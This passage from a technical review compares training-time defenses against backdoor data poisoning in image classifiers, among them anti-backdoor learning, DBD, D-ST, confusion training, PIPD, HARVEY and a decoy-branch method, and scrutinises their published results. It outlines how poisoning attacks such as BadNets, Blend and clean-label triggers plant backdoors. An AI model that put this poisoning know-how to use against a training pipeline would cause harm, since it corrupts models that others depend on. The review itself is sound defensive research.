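When the poisoning rate rises but the number of isolated images stays at 500, more poisoned images remain to work against unlearning. The table shows how attack success rates changed on CIFAR-10, along with the total weight of the remaining poisoned images relative to a weight of 1 for the isolated set. These weights are calculated from the formula, assuming that all 500 isolated images are poisoned.

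| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images left behind | Their total weight | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 0.09 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 24,500 | 0.49 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 34,500 | 0.70 | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

The success rates generally rise with the weight, as the explanation predicts. But the weight is below 1 even at 70% poisoning, so unlearning should still outweigh the remaining poison if all the poisoned images respond in the same way. They may respond differently. For example, the Dynamic attack gives each image its own trigger, so unlearning the trigger on one image could have less effect on another. The network may also have learned the backdoor more firmly at higher poisoning rates. The paper isn't fully clear about whether the last 20 epochs used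 the remaining images. If they didn't, the remaining poison had no effect during unlearning, and the rise must have another cause.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that the defense fails when 70% of the training data is poisoned, but argued that nobody should train on such a dataset. A trainer would also have a good chance of noticing the attack at 50%. If the attacker relabeled 25,000 images of other classes as airplanes, 60% of the training set would be labeled "airplane", compared with 10% in the original CIFAR-10.

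### The timing of isolation

Li and colleagues also tried isolating the images after epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40. They judged epoch 20 best overall, though the differences were mostly small. The BadNets attack's success rate ranged from 1.1% (at epoch 10) to 4.1%. The Dynamic attack showed the largest difference, with a success rate of 25.3% when isolation came after epoch 10 and 18.5% after epoch 20. Clean accuracy tended to be slightly lower with isolation after epoch 40.

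The threshold probably explains why the timing matters so little. It keeps clean images from reaching low losses and mixing with the poisoned ones, so the trainer doesn't have to find the epoch at which the gap is widest.

However, isolation happens only once. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, 2023) points out that poisoned images can end up among the supposedly clean ones and that this is hard to correct later. Conversely, if most of the isolated images are clean, unlearning has little information about the trigger and may damage what the network has learned about ordinary images.

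### Unlearning can go too far

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so unlearning can keep raising it indefinitely. In the released log, the average loss on triggered test images, measured against the target label, reached 19.3 after four epochs of unlearning. That corresponds to a probability of about four in a billion for the target class. The network seems to have learned to avoid predicting the target class whenever the trigger is present.

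Even then, the trigger may still have an effect. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that ordinary gradient ascent, the method used here to raise the loss, can shift a trigger's effect to other classes instead of eliminating it. For example, the network might stop classifying patched trucks as airplanes and start classifying them as ships. The paper proposes adding a penalty that changes during training and limits how far the loss rises.

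The usual attack success rate would miss such a shift because it counts only images assigned to the attacker's target class. Some of Li and colleagues' results are low enough to suggest a shift. A network with 88% clean accuracy and evenly spread mistakes would assign about 1.3% of images from other classes to the target class even without a backdoor. After unlearning, the success rate was only 0.09% for SIG and 0% for CL. This is only a hint, because real mistakes are not spread evenly. A better test would check how often the network assigns triggered images to their true classes.

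### The cost of isolating clean images

Anti-backdoor learning always isolates the same share of the training set, even if the set contains no poison. A trainer who uses it on clean CIFAR-10 data isolates 500 clean images and then trains the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues measured the effect on clean accuracy by applying the defense to unpoisoned data:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Anti-backdoor learning |
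|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| GTSRB | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet subset | 89.9% | 88.3% |

The loss of 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points is fairly small, perhaps because the learning rate during unlearning is low. The random changes to the images in the middle stage may also hide some of the damage.

Li and colleagues tested isolation rates from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10. Isolating more images lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. When 10% of the training images are poisoned, isolating 20% means raising the loss on at least 5,000 clean images, even if the isolated set includes every poisoned one. Li and colleagues found that isolation rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks they tested.

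This makes one of their comparisons hard to interpret. They list anti-backdoor learning as the best of eleven unlearning methods at a 20% isolation rate, with an attack success rate of 3.04% and a clean accuracy of 86.11%. They report exactly the same figures at 1%. Since clean accuracy fell at higher isolation rates, the 20% comparison probably reuses the 1% result. The comparison at 1% is more informative, and in it the other methods barely weakened the backdoor.

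Low poisoning rates create a similar problem because the isolated set can be larger than the poisoned set. Four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tested reached nearly 100% success with 0.5% poison, or 250 CIFAR-10 images. Isolating 1% of the training set, or 500 images, would then include at least 250 clean ones. The trainer could isolate fewer images but would have to guess how many. Li and colleagues tested the defense only at poisoning rates of 1% or higher.

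Isolation adds modestly to computing time. It took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training took about 40 minutes, and about 140 seconds on the ImageNet subset, where ordinary training took 80 minutes.

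## Why do some defenses discard the examples learned last?

Anti-backdoor learning treats the images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned. Other defenses keep those images and discard the ones with the highest loss, and in some experiments this stopped the backdoor too. Both approaches can work because whether poisoned images have higher or lower loss than clean ones depends on how much of the data is poisoned and on whether the network that computes the loss has learned to detect the trigger.

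### Trimming the highest losses

In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) trained networks on several kinds of flawed data and tracked accuracy on the good and bad examples separately. Early in training, accuracy was higher on the good examples, both with random label errors and with a backdoor attack that put 250 watermarked images into CIFAR-10. They proposed cleaning a dataset by removing the examples the network fits last, which wouldn't require knowing what was wrong with the data.

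Their method searches for a network and a subset of the data at the same time. Given n examples, it tries to find the weights θ and the set S of αn examples that minimize

Σ loss(example i, θ), summed over the examples in S

where α is the fraction of the data to keep. Finding the best combination exactly is intractable in general, so the trainer alternates between the two:

1. Train a network on all the data.
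2. Compute the loss on every example and select the αn examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train a new network, from random weights, on the selected examples only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ranking the whole dataset again each time.

An example that the trainer drops in one round can therefore return in the next.

In the backdoor experiment, the attacker marked images of one class with an X or an L and relabeled them as another class. The 250 poisoned images equaled 5% of the target class, or about 0.5% of the training set. Shen and Sanghavi set α to 0.98, so each round discarded about 1,000 images, at least 750 of them clean. They stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained fully in the fifth.

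Across four pairs of classes, the attack success rate fell from 96.3–98.1% to 0.1–1.3%, while clean accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. Discarding 750 clean images out of 50,000 does little harm, but trimming, unlike unlearning, has to remove nearly all the poison.

Without early stopping, the defense performed poorly. An ordinary network had learned the backdoor almost perfectly by the end of training, so the poisoned images no longer had a high loss. The method has to rank the images before that happens.

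Shen and Sanghavi also proved that their method works for linear and some related models. For the linear model, if enough of the data is clean and α is below the clean share, each round at least halves the distance to the correct weights, apart from an error due to noise. But the bad examples in these proofs have wrong outputs and unaltered inputs, as mislabeled examples do, so the proofs don't cover triggers, which alter the input. Shen and Sanghavi leave open when the order of learning would be different.

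### Does the type of attack explain the conflict?

In their 2021 paper on anti-backdoor learning, Li and colleagues replied that Shen and Sanghavi had tested only simple BadNets attacks. This doesn't explain much, because BadNets was among the attacks that Li and colleagues' own networks learned fastest.

Measuring accuracy instead of loss doesn't explain the conflict either. Ying and Wu also measured accuracy, on a network of the same family and depth, and found the opposite order under BadNets. However, they poisoned 10% of the data, about twenty times the share in Shen and Sanghavi's experiment.

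The poisoning rate is a more likely explanation. In the earlier linear example, the trigger feature must be 4 times as strong as the class feature for poisoned examples to lead after the first step at a 10% poisoning rate. At 0.5%, it must be about 20 times as strong, and below about 14 times, the loss on poisoned examples rises at first. The network also sees the trigger only a twentieth as often in each epoch at 0.5% as at 10%.

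The experiments also differed in the shape of the trigger and in the classes the poisoned images came from, so the rate may not be the only cause. Training the same network on the same watermark at both rates would be a better test.

Another of Shen and Sanghavi's experiments helps separate the effect of the trigger from that of the label. They mislabeled 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, giving all the mislabeled images from each class the same wrong label. The network was still more accurate on the correctly labeled images early in training. A shared wrong label was therefore not enough to make the bad examples quick to learn, even when there were many of them.

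This makes trimming risky for a trainer who doesn't know the poisoning rate. If 10% of 50,000 training images are poisoned and the network learns them first, discarding the 2% with the highest loss removes 1,000 difficult clean images and keeps all 5,000 poisoned ones.

### Features learned without labels

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make poisoned images hard to fit at any poisoning rate. Their decoupling-based defense (DBD) first trains most of the network without labels, so that this part is not trained to associate the trigger with the target class.

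This stage used SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image. It trains the network to produce similar internal features for the two copies and different features for other images. The alterations, which include cropping, flipping, blurring and color changes, can also damage the trigger.

In the second stage, the trainer freezes this part of the network and trains only the final layers, using all the images and their labels. The trainer then ranks the images by loss and treats the half with the lowest losses as credible. In the third stage, the trainer removes the labels from the other half and fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a method for learning from labeled and unlabeled images together. The trainer repeats the ranking after every epoch of this stage.

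Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images formed a separate cluster in the network's features after ordinary training with labels. After training without labels, a poisoned image lay close to other images of its true class.

This reverses the order of the losses. Suppose 5,000 patched images come equally from the nine classes other than "airplane". About 556 of the 5,000 trucks have a patch and the label "airplane", and the other 4,444 are clean. If the frozen features contain no information about the patch, the final layers can't distinguish the two groups. At best they give every truck a probability of 0.89 for "truck" and 0.11 for "airplane". The loss is 0.12 on the clean trucks and 2.2 on the patched ones. This matches the linear example with a trigger feature of zero strength, so a poisoned example behaves exactly like a mislabeled one.

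The defense also trains the final layers with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that puts less pressure on them to fit wrong labels. It is a weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, and Huang and colleagues gave the reverse part ten times the weight. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the score for the given label is about twice as large when the label's probability p is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. With reverse cross-entropy, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. Labels with very low predicted probability therefore have little effect on the final layers. In a test with 20% BadNets poison, switching to symmetric cross-entropy widened the gap between poisoned and clean images.

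Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the defense on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% BadNets poison:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.9% | 100% |
| DBD, but with features learned from labels | 93.7% | 100% |
| Frozen features learned without labels, ordinary cross-entropy | 82.3% | 5.2% |
| The same features, symmetric cross-entropy | 82.3% | 5.1% |
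| Complete DBD | 92.4% | 1.0% |

Learning features without labels provided most of the protection against this attack. Freezing those features lowered clean accuracy, and the last stage mainly restored it. Changing the loss function made more difference against Blend, lowering the attack success rate from 12.2% to 6.2%.

### Why a correct label gets through

The ranking offers no such protection against clean-label attacks. A patched airplane with the label "airplane" lies among other airplanes, and the final layers fit its label easily, so it tends to land in the credible half and keep its label. In the third stage, the whole network trains on these labels and can learn the trigger.

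Some images in dirty-label attacks get through in the same way. If the attacker picks images at random from all ten classes, about a tenth of them already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct.

Even so, Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates of only 0.01% and 0.34% for two versions of the clean-label attack CL. The adversarial noise in CL may have pushed some poisoned airplanes away from the clean ones in the network's features, which would have raised their loss. The attack was also fairly small, poisoning 25% of the target class. A trainer could not rely on either condition for clean-label attacks in general.

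### Splitting the data as training proceeds

DBD keeps the labels on half the data, whatever the poisoning rate. The adaptive splitting defense of Gao and colleagues updates its split between a clean pool and a polluted pool during training. Unlike DBD, it needs trusted images to start, ten per class (100 in total for CIFAR-10). Both defenses treat a low loss as evidence that an image is clean. The trusted images let the network start learning the main task before it has learned the trigger, so images with wrong labels should have a high loss.

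Difficult clean images have a high loss too, so a split by loss puts them in the polluted pool. If they all stay there, the network never uses their labels. The defense therefore makes a second split to recover these images.

In principle, a trainer can distinguish poisoned images from difficult clean ones by how quickly their loss falls, though not by their loss at a single moment. If the trainer briefly trains a copy of the network on all the labels, the loss should fall faster on the poisoned images, because they share a trigger, than on the difficult clean images, which have less in common. High loss under the original network and a rapid fall in loss under the copy would then both be signs of poison.

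### Sorting by movement instead of loss

In 2022, Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, proposed a defense called D-ST that doesn't rank the images by loss at all. It first trains a network on the poisoned data for a few epochs, long enough to learn the backdoor. Then it rotates and distorts each image slightly and measures

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

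where f(x) is the network's feature vector for the image x, and τ(x) is the altered image.

The patch dominates the features of a patched truck. Rotating the image disturbs the patch, so the features move back toward those of ordinary trucks, and Δ is large. The features of a clean truck change less. D-ST treats the 20% of images with the smallest Δ as clean, the 5% with the largest as poisoned, and the remaining 75% as uncertain.

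It then trains new features, using labels only for the clean set, and adds a classifier trained on that set. A small extra term raises the classifier's loss on the few suspected images in the poisoned set to unlearn them, much as anti-backdoor learning does. The defense still relies on the network learning the backdoor early, since a network that does not respond to the patch would show no unusual movement.

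Chen and colleagues reported that, at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, seven attacks had a mean success rate of 1.2% against their defense, with a clean accuracy of 91.7%. Under the same conditions, the mean success rate against DBD was 96.4%.

### Conflicting results for DBD

Zhao and Wressnegger later ran both defenses as comparisons for HARVEY, their own defense, which trains a reference model to recognize poison. Three papers therefore report attack success rates for DBD on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

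| Attack | Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0% | 100% | 14.7% |
| Blend | 1.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 0.4% | Not tested | 15.3% |
| CL | 0.01% and 0.34% | 99.9% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues poisoned less of the data (5% for most attacks and 2.5% for CL), but they also reported that DBD still worked at 20%. The two later papers promoted rival defenses, so their DBD results deserve some caution. However, Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both the DBD and D-ST papers, so unfamiliarity with DBD probably doesn't explain its poor results in the D-ST paper.

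A simpler baseline in the D-ST paper suggests that DBD can fail when the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. Chen and colleagues trained features with SimCLR, then trained an ordinary classifier on all the labels. The attack success rate was 2.6% for BadNets and 5.2% for Trojan, but at least 99% for SIG and two versions of Blend. The faint patterns apparently survived SimCLR's cropping and recoloring, and the features retained them. The premise that a poisoned image stays near its true class doesn't seem to hold for such triggers.

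With BadNets, the baseline's features seem to have been safe, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after complete DBD. The network probably learned the backdoor during the last stage, when the whole network was trained on the labels in the credible half. Chen and colleagues blamed the symmetric cross-entropy loss for failing to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger found that ranking by reverse cross-entropy alone improved the split, but the Blend attack still succeeded 96.8% of the time.

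### How much poison stayed in the clean set

Zhao and Wressnegger also counted the poisoned images among those that each defense kept as clean. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for CL, which poisoned half the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the poisoned share of the images kept as clean:

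| Attack | DBD, CIFAR-10 | DBD, Tiny-ImageNet | D-ST, CIFAR-10 | D-ST, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.7% (2.9%) | 100% (19.9%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.2% (0.0%) |
| Trojan | 100% (8.9%) | 100% (19.6%) | 0.2% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Blend | 99.9% (11.6%) | 100% (19.9%) | 55.5% (0.4%) | 97.6% (10.2%) |
| Dynamic | 83.2% (11.6%) | 100% (19.9%) | 22.0% (1.3%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| WaNet | 15.3% (2.8%) | 100% (19.2%) | 99.7% (8.3%) | 26.3% (0.9%) |
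| CL | 100% (omitted) | 100% (1.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.5%) |

The omitted figure is unreliable because the published values for CL are identical for two different networks and imply twice as many poisoned images as the attack was supposed to use.

For every attack except CL, a random half of the images would contain 10% poison. On CIFAR-10, the half that DBD judged credible contained much less than that against BadNets and WaNet, and slightly more against Blend and Dynamic. The attacker chose images at random from all classes, so about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images already belonged to the target class and had correct labels. If all of these stayed in the credible half, they would make up 2% of it. DBD's best results are close to this limit.

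On Tiny-ImageNet, almost all the poisoned images ended up in the half that DBD kept, so they must have had some of the lowest losses. Zhao and Wressnegger attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning good features for this dataset, which they said left the losses of clean and poisoned images interleaved. But with interleaved losses, about 10% of the kept half would have been poisoned, and the observed share was nearly 20%.

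Class sizes may account for this. After the attack, about 10,450 of the 100,000 images have the target label, while each other class has about 450 clean images left. A classifier that learned only these frequencies would have a loss of about 2.3 on every poisoned image and 5.4 on clean images from the other classes. With weak features, DBD could select poisoned images over clean ones even if the network never detected the trigger. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives losses of 1.7 and 2.4, a smaller gap that better features can more easily overcome. Huang and colleagues had also reported success on ImageNet images, but they used only 30 classes.

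D-ST did better overall, but its results varied with the attack and the network. On CIFAR-10 with the small WideResNet-16-1, all five dirty-label attacks succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. Under the Dynamic attack, only 0.7% of the images kept as clean (roughly 180) were poisoned, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, D-ST kept about 95% of the images poisoned by CL, yet that attack almost never succeeded, so the protection must have come from how D-ST trains after the split.

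The D-ST figures for remaining poison may not apply to the defense as Chen and colleagues designed it. Zhao and Wressnegger state that they set the clean share to 20%, but their published precision and recall imply that they kept between about 32% and 93% of CIFAR-10 as clean. A smaller clean set of only the images whose features changed least might have contained less poison.

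## Can a model be trained to learn only the backdoor?

Ordinary training may leave only a small difference between poisoned and clean examples, and the attacker can influence its size. But Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that the defender controls the training, and so can train a separate model just to enlarge that difference. This model doesn't need to be accurate. Ideally, it would respond only to the trigger, so it would predict the given label for poisoned examples and get the clean ones wrong.

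### Making the clean data hard to learn

Qi and colleagues' method, confusion training, needs a small set of images that the trainer knows to be free of triggers. For CIFAR-10, 250 to 2,000 images are enough. The trainer first trains a network normally on the whole poisoned dataset, so it learns the backdoor. Training then continues with two batches at a time. One batch comes from the poisoned dataset, with the labels unchanged. The other consists of trusted images with random wrong labels. The network minimizes

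[loss on the ordinary batch + (λ − 1) · loss on the mislabeled batch] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the mislabeled batch counts for more.

The wrong labels contradict what the network has learned about trucks and airplanes, but not the link between the trigger and the target class, because the trusted images have no trigger. To see how large λ has to be, suppose the network can't memorize individual pictures. In training, trucks labeled "truck" have a weight of 1, and trucks labeled as one of the nine other classes have a total weight of λ − 1. The network's best prediction for a truck is then a probability of 1/λ for "truck" and (λ − 1)/(9λ) for each other class. Once λ exceeds 10, "truck" becomes the least likely answer for a truck without a patch, but the network can still classify a truck with a patch as "airplane".

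Real networks can memorize images, so the trainer draws new wrong labels at every step. The trainer repeats the procedure for several rounds and drops some of the images with the highest loss after each round. Most of these are clean, so the poisoned share of the remaining data rises. At the end, the trainer flags images whose label matches the network's prediction, but only in classes that a clustering step identifies as likely targets. The trusted images don't need labels, because the first network's predictions are accurate enough for the trainer to choose labels that are wrong.

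Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. It found between 96% and 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean ones. Two of the attacks are designed to hide the difference between poisoned and clean images in the network's internal representations. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images from these two attacks, while confusion training found about 96%. When CIFAR-10 contained no poison, confusion training still flagged 2.2% of the images, or about 1,100.

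Confusion training depends less on the learning-speed gap than the other defenses in this section do. It starts from a network that has finished ordinary training, so the network only needs to have learned the backdoor by the end of that training.

### Stopping the first model early

*Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang et al., 2023) proposes causality-inspired backdoor defense (CBD), which needs no trusted images. CBD stops training a first model early, when it should have learned the trigger but little of the main task. It then trains a second model on the same data and penalizes it for sharing information with the first. The penalty is meant to make the second model learn what the first one missed.

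The early model inevitably learns something about ordinary images too, and the penalty may make the second model rely less on that information. This could explain why CBD lowered clean accuracy when other researchers tested it. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger measured an average of about 90%, compared with 94% without a defense. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a larger drop, from 94.5% to 84.7%, over a different set of attacks.

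The two papers also give very different attack success rates for CBD, although both used CIFAR-10 and a 10% poisoning rate for these attacks:

| Attack and network | Zhao and Wressnegger | *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, WideResNet-16-1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Blend, WideResNet-16-1 | 85.1% | 2.0% |
| BadNets, ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Blend, ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 15.3% |
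| Dynamic, ResNet-18 | 69.1% | 33.8% |
| WaNet, ResNet-18 | 32.7% | 79.7% |

Both found that CBD worked poorly against Dynamic and WaNet on the ResNet-18. These attacks use more complicated triggers than a fixed patch, so the first model may have stopped training before it learned them properly. But on the smaller WideResNet-16-1, Zhao and Wressnegger measured attack success rates of only 1.0% for Dynamic and 2.0% for WaNet, so the type of trigger can't be the whole explanation.

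### Finding the neurons that respond to the trigger

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) uses low loss only to find a small starting set of suspected poisoned images. Its defense, PIPD, trains a network with the threshold loss from anti-backdoor learning, then treats the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.

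PIPD compares how strongly the network's channels respond to the two groups. A channel is one of the feature detectors in a convolutional layer. For each channel, PIPD calculates

d = highest response among the suspects − (mean response to clean images + 3 · their standard deviation)

A large d means that at least one suspect produces a response well outside the usual range for clean images. PIPD selects the channels with the largest d in each layer, adds up each image's responses in those channels, and clusters the whole dataset into two groups by this total.

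PIPD then adds the images it has judged clean to the clean group and repeats the comparison with the same 1% of suspects. A larger clean group gives a better estimate of the normal range of responses, which makes it easier to select the right channels. At a 20% poisoning rate, the attack success rate after one round of isolation was 99.8% for BadNets and 98.7% for Blend. After three rounds, both rates were below 1%.

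After isolation, the network trains on the clean group and unlearns the poisoned group. Unlike anti-backdoor learning, PIPD stops raising the loss on a poisoned image once the network no longer predicts the image's given label. This helps keep unlearning from reducing accuracy on clean images.

Across seven attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, PIPD isolated 99.95% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of the clean ones. The poisoning rate was 5% for dirty-label attacks and 8% for clean-label ones. Isolation was slightly worse at higher rates. At 30%, PIPD still isolated at least 98.5% of the poisoned images, but it left about 230 poisoned images from the Trojan attack in the clean group.

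Chen and colleagues measured a mean attack success rate of 0.43% for PIPD across nine attacks. In the decoy-shortcut experiments, the mean was 5.3% with the same type of network, but those experiments used more poison and included stronger clean-label attacks, two of which succeeded about 15% of the time.

### How HARVEY trains a model on the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger's defense, HARVEY, trains a reference model to become steadily better at recognizing poisoned images and worse at recognizing clean ones. It ranks images by reverse cross-entropy, C(1 − p), where p is the probability of the given label and C is a constant. The procedure has four stages:

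1. The trainer trains a network normally for 20 epochs. The half of the dataset with the lowest reverse cross-entropy becomes the suspected poison, and the other half the suspected clean data.
2. The trainer discards this network and starts a new reference model. In each round, the model trains on suspected poison for ten epochs and unlearns suspected clean data for one. The trainer then splits the whole dataset again, treating images with a loss below C/2 as suspected poison.
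3. The trainer uses the reference model from the first round to recover clean images from the final set of suspects.
4. The trainer discards the remaining suspects and trains a new network normally on everything else for 100 epochs.

After the first round, the reference model trains only on the half of the suspects with the lowest loss. If 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images are poisoned, the first 25,000 suspects contain at most 5,000 poisoned images, or 20%. If later rounds keep most of the poisoned images and remove clean ones, the poisoned share rises, and the reference model learns the trigger more strongly. The trainer adds some images from underrepresented classes so that each class keeps at least 1% of its original number.

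In each round, training on the suspects uses the threshold loss from anti-backdoor learning, with a very low threshold of 0.01, to avoid overfitting the clean images among them. Unlearning could make training unstable, so it has a weight of only 0.01 and applies only to images whose labels match the model's current predictions.

In an experiment with the Blend attack, the split stabilized after about ten rounds. But the final reference model also had a low loss on many clean images from the target class. Nearly all the poisoned images have that label, so a model trained mostly on them can do well by predicting it very often. If the trainer discarded all the suspected images, the final network would be poor at recognizing the target class.

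The reference model from the first round trained on a more varied set of images and still distinguishes clean target-class images from poisoned ones. The trainer therefore recovers any suspect with a high loss under this model.

### The threshold in HARVEY

Splitting at C/2 marks an image as suspicious when the reference model gives its label a probability p above 0.5, because that is when the loss C(1 − p) is below C/2. This holds for any value of C, which helps because the published settings are inconsistent. Zhao and Wressnegger define C as −ln 10⁻⁵, or about 11.5, but give the threshold as 4.6052, which is half of −ln 10⁻⁴. If their program used both values, the cutoff would be p = 0.6.

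They also argue that reverse cross-entropy separates poisoned and clean images better than ordinary cross-entropy. In one test, they used ordinary cross-entropy instead to split the data, apparently with a threshold of 5.0. Clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.8% under Blend and from 93.6% to 84.1% under WaNet. But an ordinary cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a label probability of 0.7%, so the program would have flagged any image with a higher probability as suspect, including many clean ones.

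An ordinary cross-entropy threshold of 0.69 would give the same split as C/2, since −ln 0.5 is 0.69. But reverse cross-entropy's range has an obvious midpoint, so the trainer can choose a reasonable threshold without knowing which images are poisoned.

### HARVEY's results

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY under the same conditions as DBD and D-ST, with six attacks and 10% poison for all but CL. Recall is the share of poisoned images that HARVEY removed, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned:

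| Measure | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Highest attack success rate | 1.83% | 1.22% | 0.48% |
| Mean clean accuracy | 88.9% | 93.5% | 57.1% |
| Mean clean accuracy, no defense | 89.6% | 93.8% | 57.0% |
| Mean recall | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Mean precision | 67.4% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

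The ResNet-18 figures come from the results for individual attacks. The paper's summary gives a mean attack success rate of 0.85% and a maximum of 1.43%, which don't match those results.

On CIFAR-10, about a third of the images that HARVEY removed were clean. With 5,000 poisoned images, a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 66%, it would discard roughly 2,600 clean images, or 6% of the clean data. This is a reasonable loss for removing nearly all the poison. The lowest recall on the ResNet-18 was 98.5%, for the WaNet attack. That left about 73 poisoned images in the final training set, but the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

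However, average clean accuracy can hide serious damage to one class. On Tiny-ImageNet, the CL attack poisoned all 500 images in the target class, and HARVEY removed 99% of them, leaving about five. The final network could hardly have learned to recognize the class from so few images. But the class makes up only 0.5% of the dataset, so even complete failure on it would lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

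When HARVEY skipped unlearning the suspected clean images, clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 fell to between 81% and 88% across four attacks, and the attack success rate rose to 7.2% for Dynamic and 8.1% for WaNet. Presumably, a reference model trained only on the suspected poisoned images still recognized many clean ones, so HARVEY removed those too.

The results support Zhao and Wressnegger's argument that it is easier to train a reference model to recognize poison than clean data. HARVEY split the data much better than DBD and D-ST did on most attacks. But the defenses also differ in how often they split the data and how they train their models. A more direct test would run the same iterative procedure twice, once to collect poisoned images and once to collect clean ones.

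### A side branch that absorbs the backdoor

The decoy-shortcut defense of August 2026 adds a small side branch to the network and doesn't divide the data. The branch runs directly from the input image to the final classifier and is meant to confine the backdoor, so the trainer removes it after training. For WideResNet-16-1, the branch has only two convolutional layers, each with an attention mechanism that highlights important parts of the image.

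The decoy branch resembles Tang and colleagues' honeypot for language models, but their honeypot shares its lowest layer with the main model. The decoy branch has its own layers, so removing it removes whatever those layers learned. On a pretrained VGG-16, two simple patch attacks succeeded about 9% and 11% of the time against the honeypot and less than 0.2% of the time against the decoy branch.

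During training, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions. Each branch's weight is the entropy of its prediction divided by the sum of both entropies. Entropy measures uncertainty, so the less certain branch gets more weight. This gives the main branch a chance to learn easy clean images that the side branch has already learned.

The same rule also gives the main branch more weight on poisoned images, which could defeat the purpose. The defense therefore adds four terms to the loss after the first epoch:

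- One pushes the two branches toward different internal features for the same image.
- One pushes them toward different predictions.
- One keeps each branch's features away from the other branch's average features for that label in the previous epoch.
- One keeps the side branch's features close to its own previous averages.

The defense needs all four terms. With none of them, the mean attack success rate across five attacks on CIFAR-10 was 90.8%. Removing one term gave a mean between 30% and 89%, while the complete defense reduced it to 0.5%. The side branch may learn the trigger first, but the main branch will still learn it later unless something prevents this.

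The size of the side branch also matters for complicated triggers. With two layers, the WaNet attack succeeded 1.3% of the time and the Dynamic attack 1.1%. With one layer or three, WaNet succeeded more than 80% of the time and Dynamic more than 65%. The one-layer branch couldn't learn these triggers well enough, while the three-layer branch learned them but its predictions became so confident that the main branch got too much weight on the poisoned images. The paper's rule for choosing the branch size from the structure of the main network selects two layers here.

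### Results from 1% to 50% poison

The decoy defense kept attack success rates close to zero in most tests at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. More poison helped the side branch learn the trigger quickly, so the defense still worked when half the data was poisoned. For clean-label attacks, the poisoning rate is the percentage of the target class that was poisoned, instead of the whole dataset. The tests at 1% left out SIG and CL because both were already weak at 10%.

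Clean accuracy varied more. At 1%, it was somewhat lower for BadNets and Blend, apparently because the side branch learned some easy clean images along with the trigger. It also fell for WaNet above 30% and for Dynamic above 40%. These two attacks also include decoy images with true labels, so when half the data is poisoned, only 30% of the dataset is entirely free of triggers under WaNet and 40% under Dynamic.

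With the defense, a ResNet-18 trained at the default poisoning rates had a mean attack success rate of 0.44% across ten attacks. Its clean accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without a defense. The defense also worked on vision transformers fine-tuned on poisoned ImageNet data. At 10% BadNets poison, it reduced the attack success rate on the largest of three models from 97.3% to 0.1%. These models had learned the clean task before they were trained on poisoned data, so the results don't show how the defense would perform on a transformer trained from random weights.

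As with unlearning, attack success rates near zero can be misleading for this defense. The rate was often exactly 0.00%, although a network's ordinary mistakes would probably put a few triggered images in the target class. The term that pushes the branches toward different predictions may train the main branch to avoid the target class when the trigger is present. In one published example, the main branch confidently assigned a BadNets image to a class that was neither the target nor the true one.

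### What each defense needs
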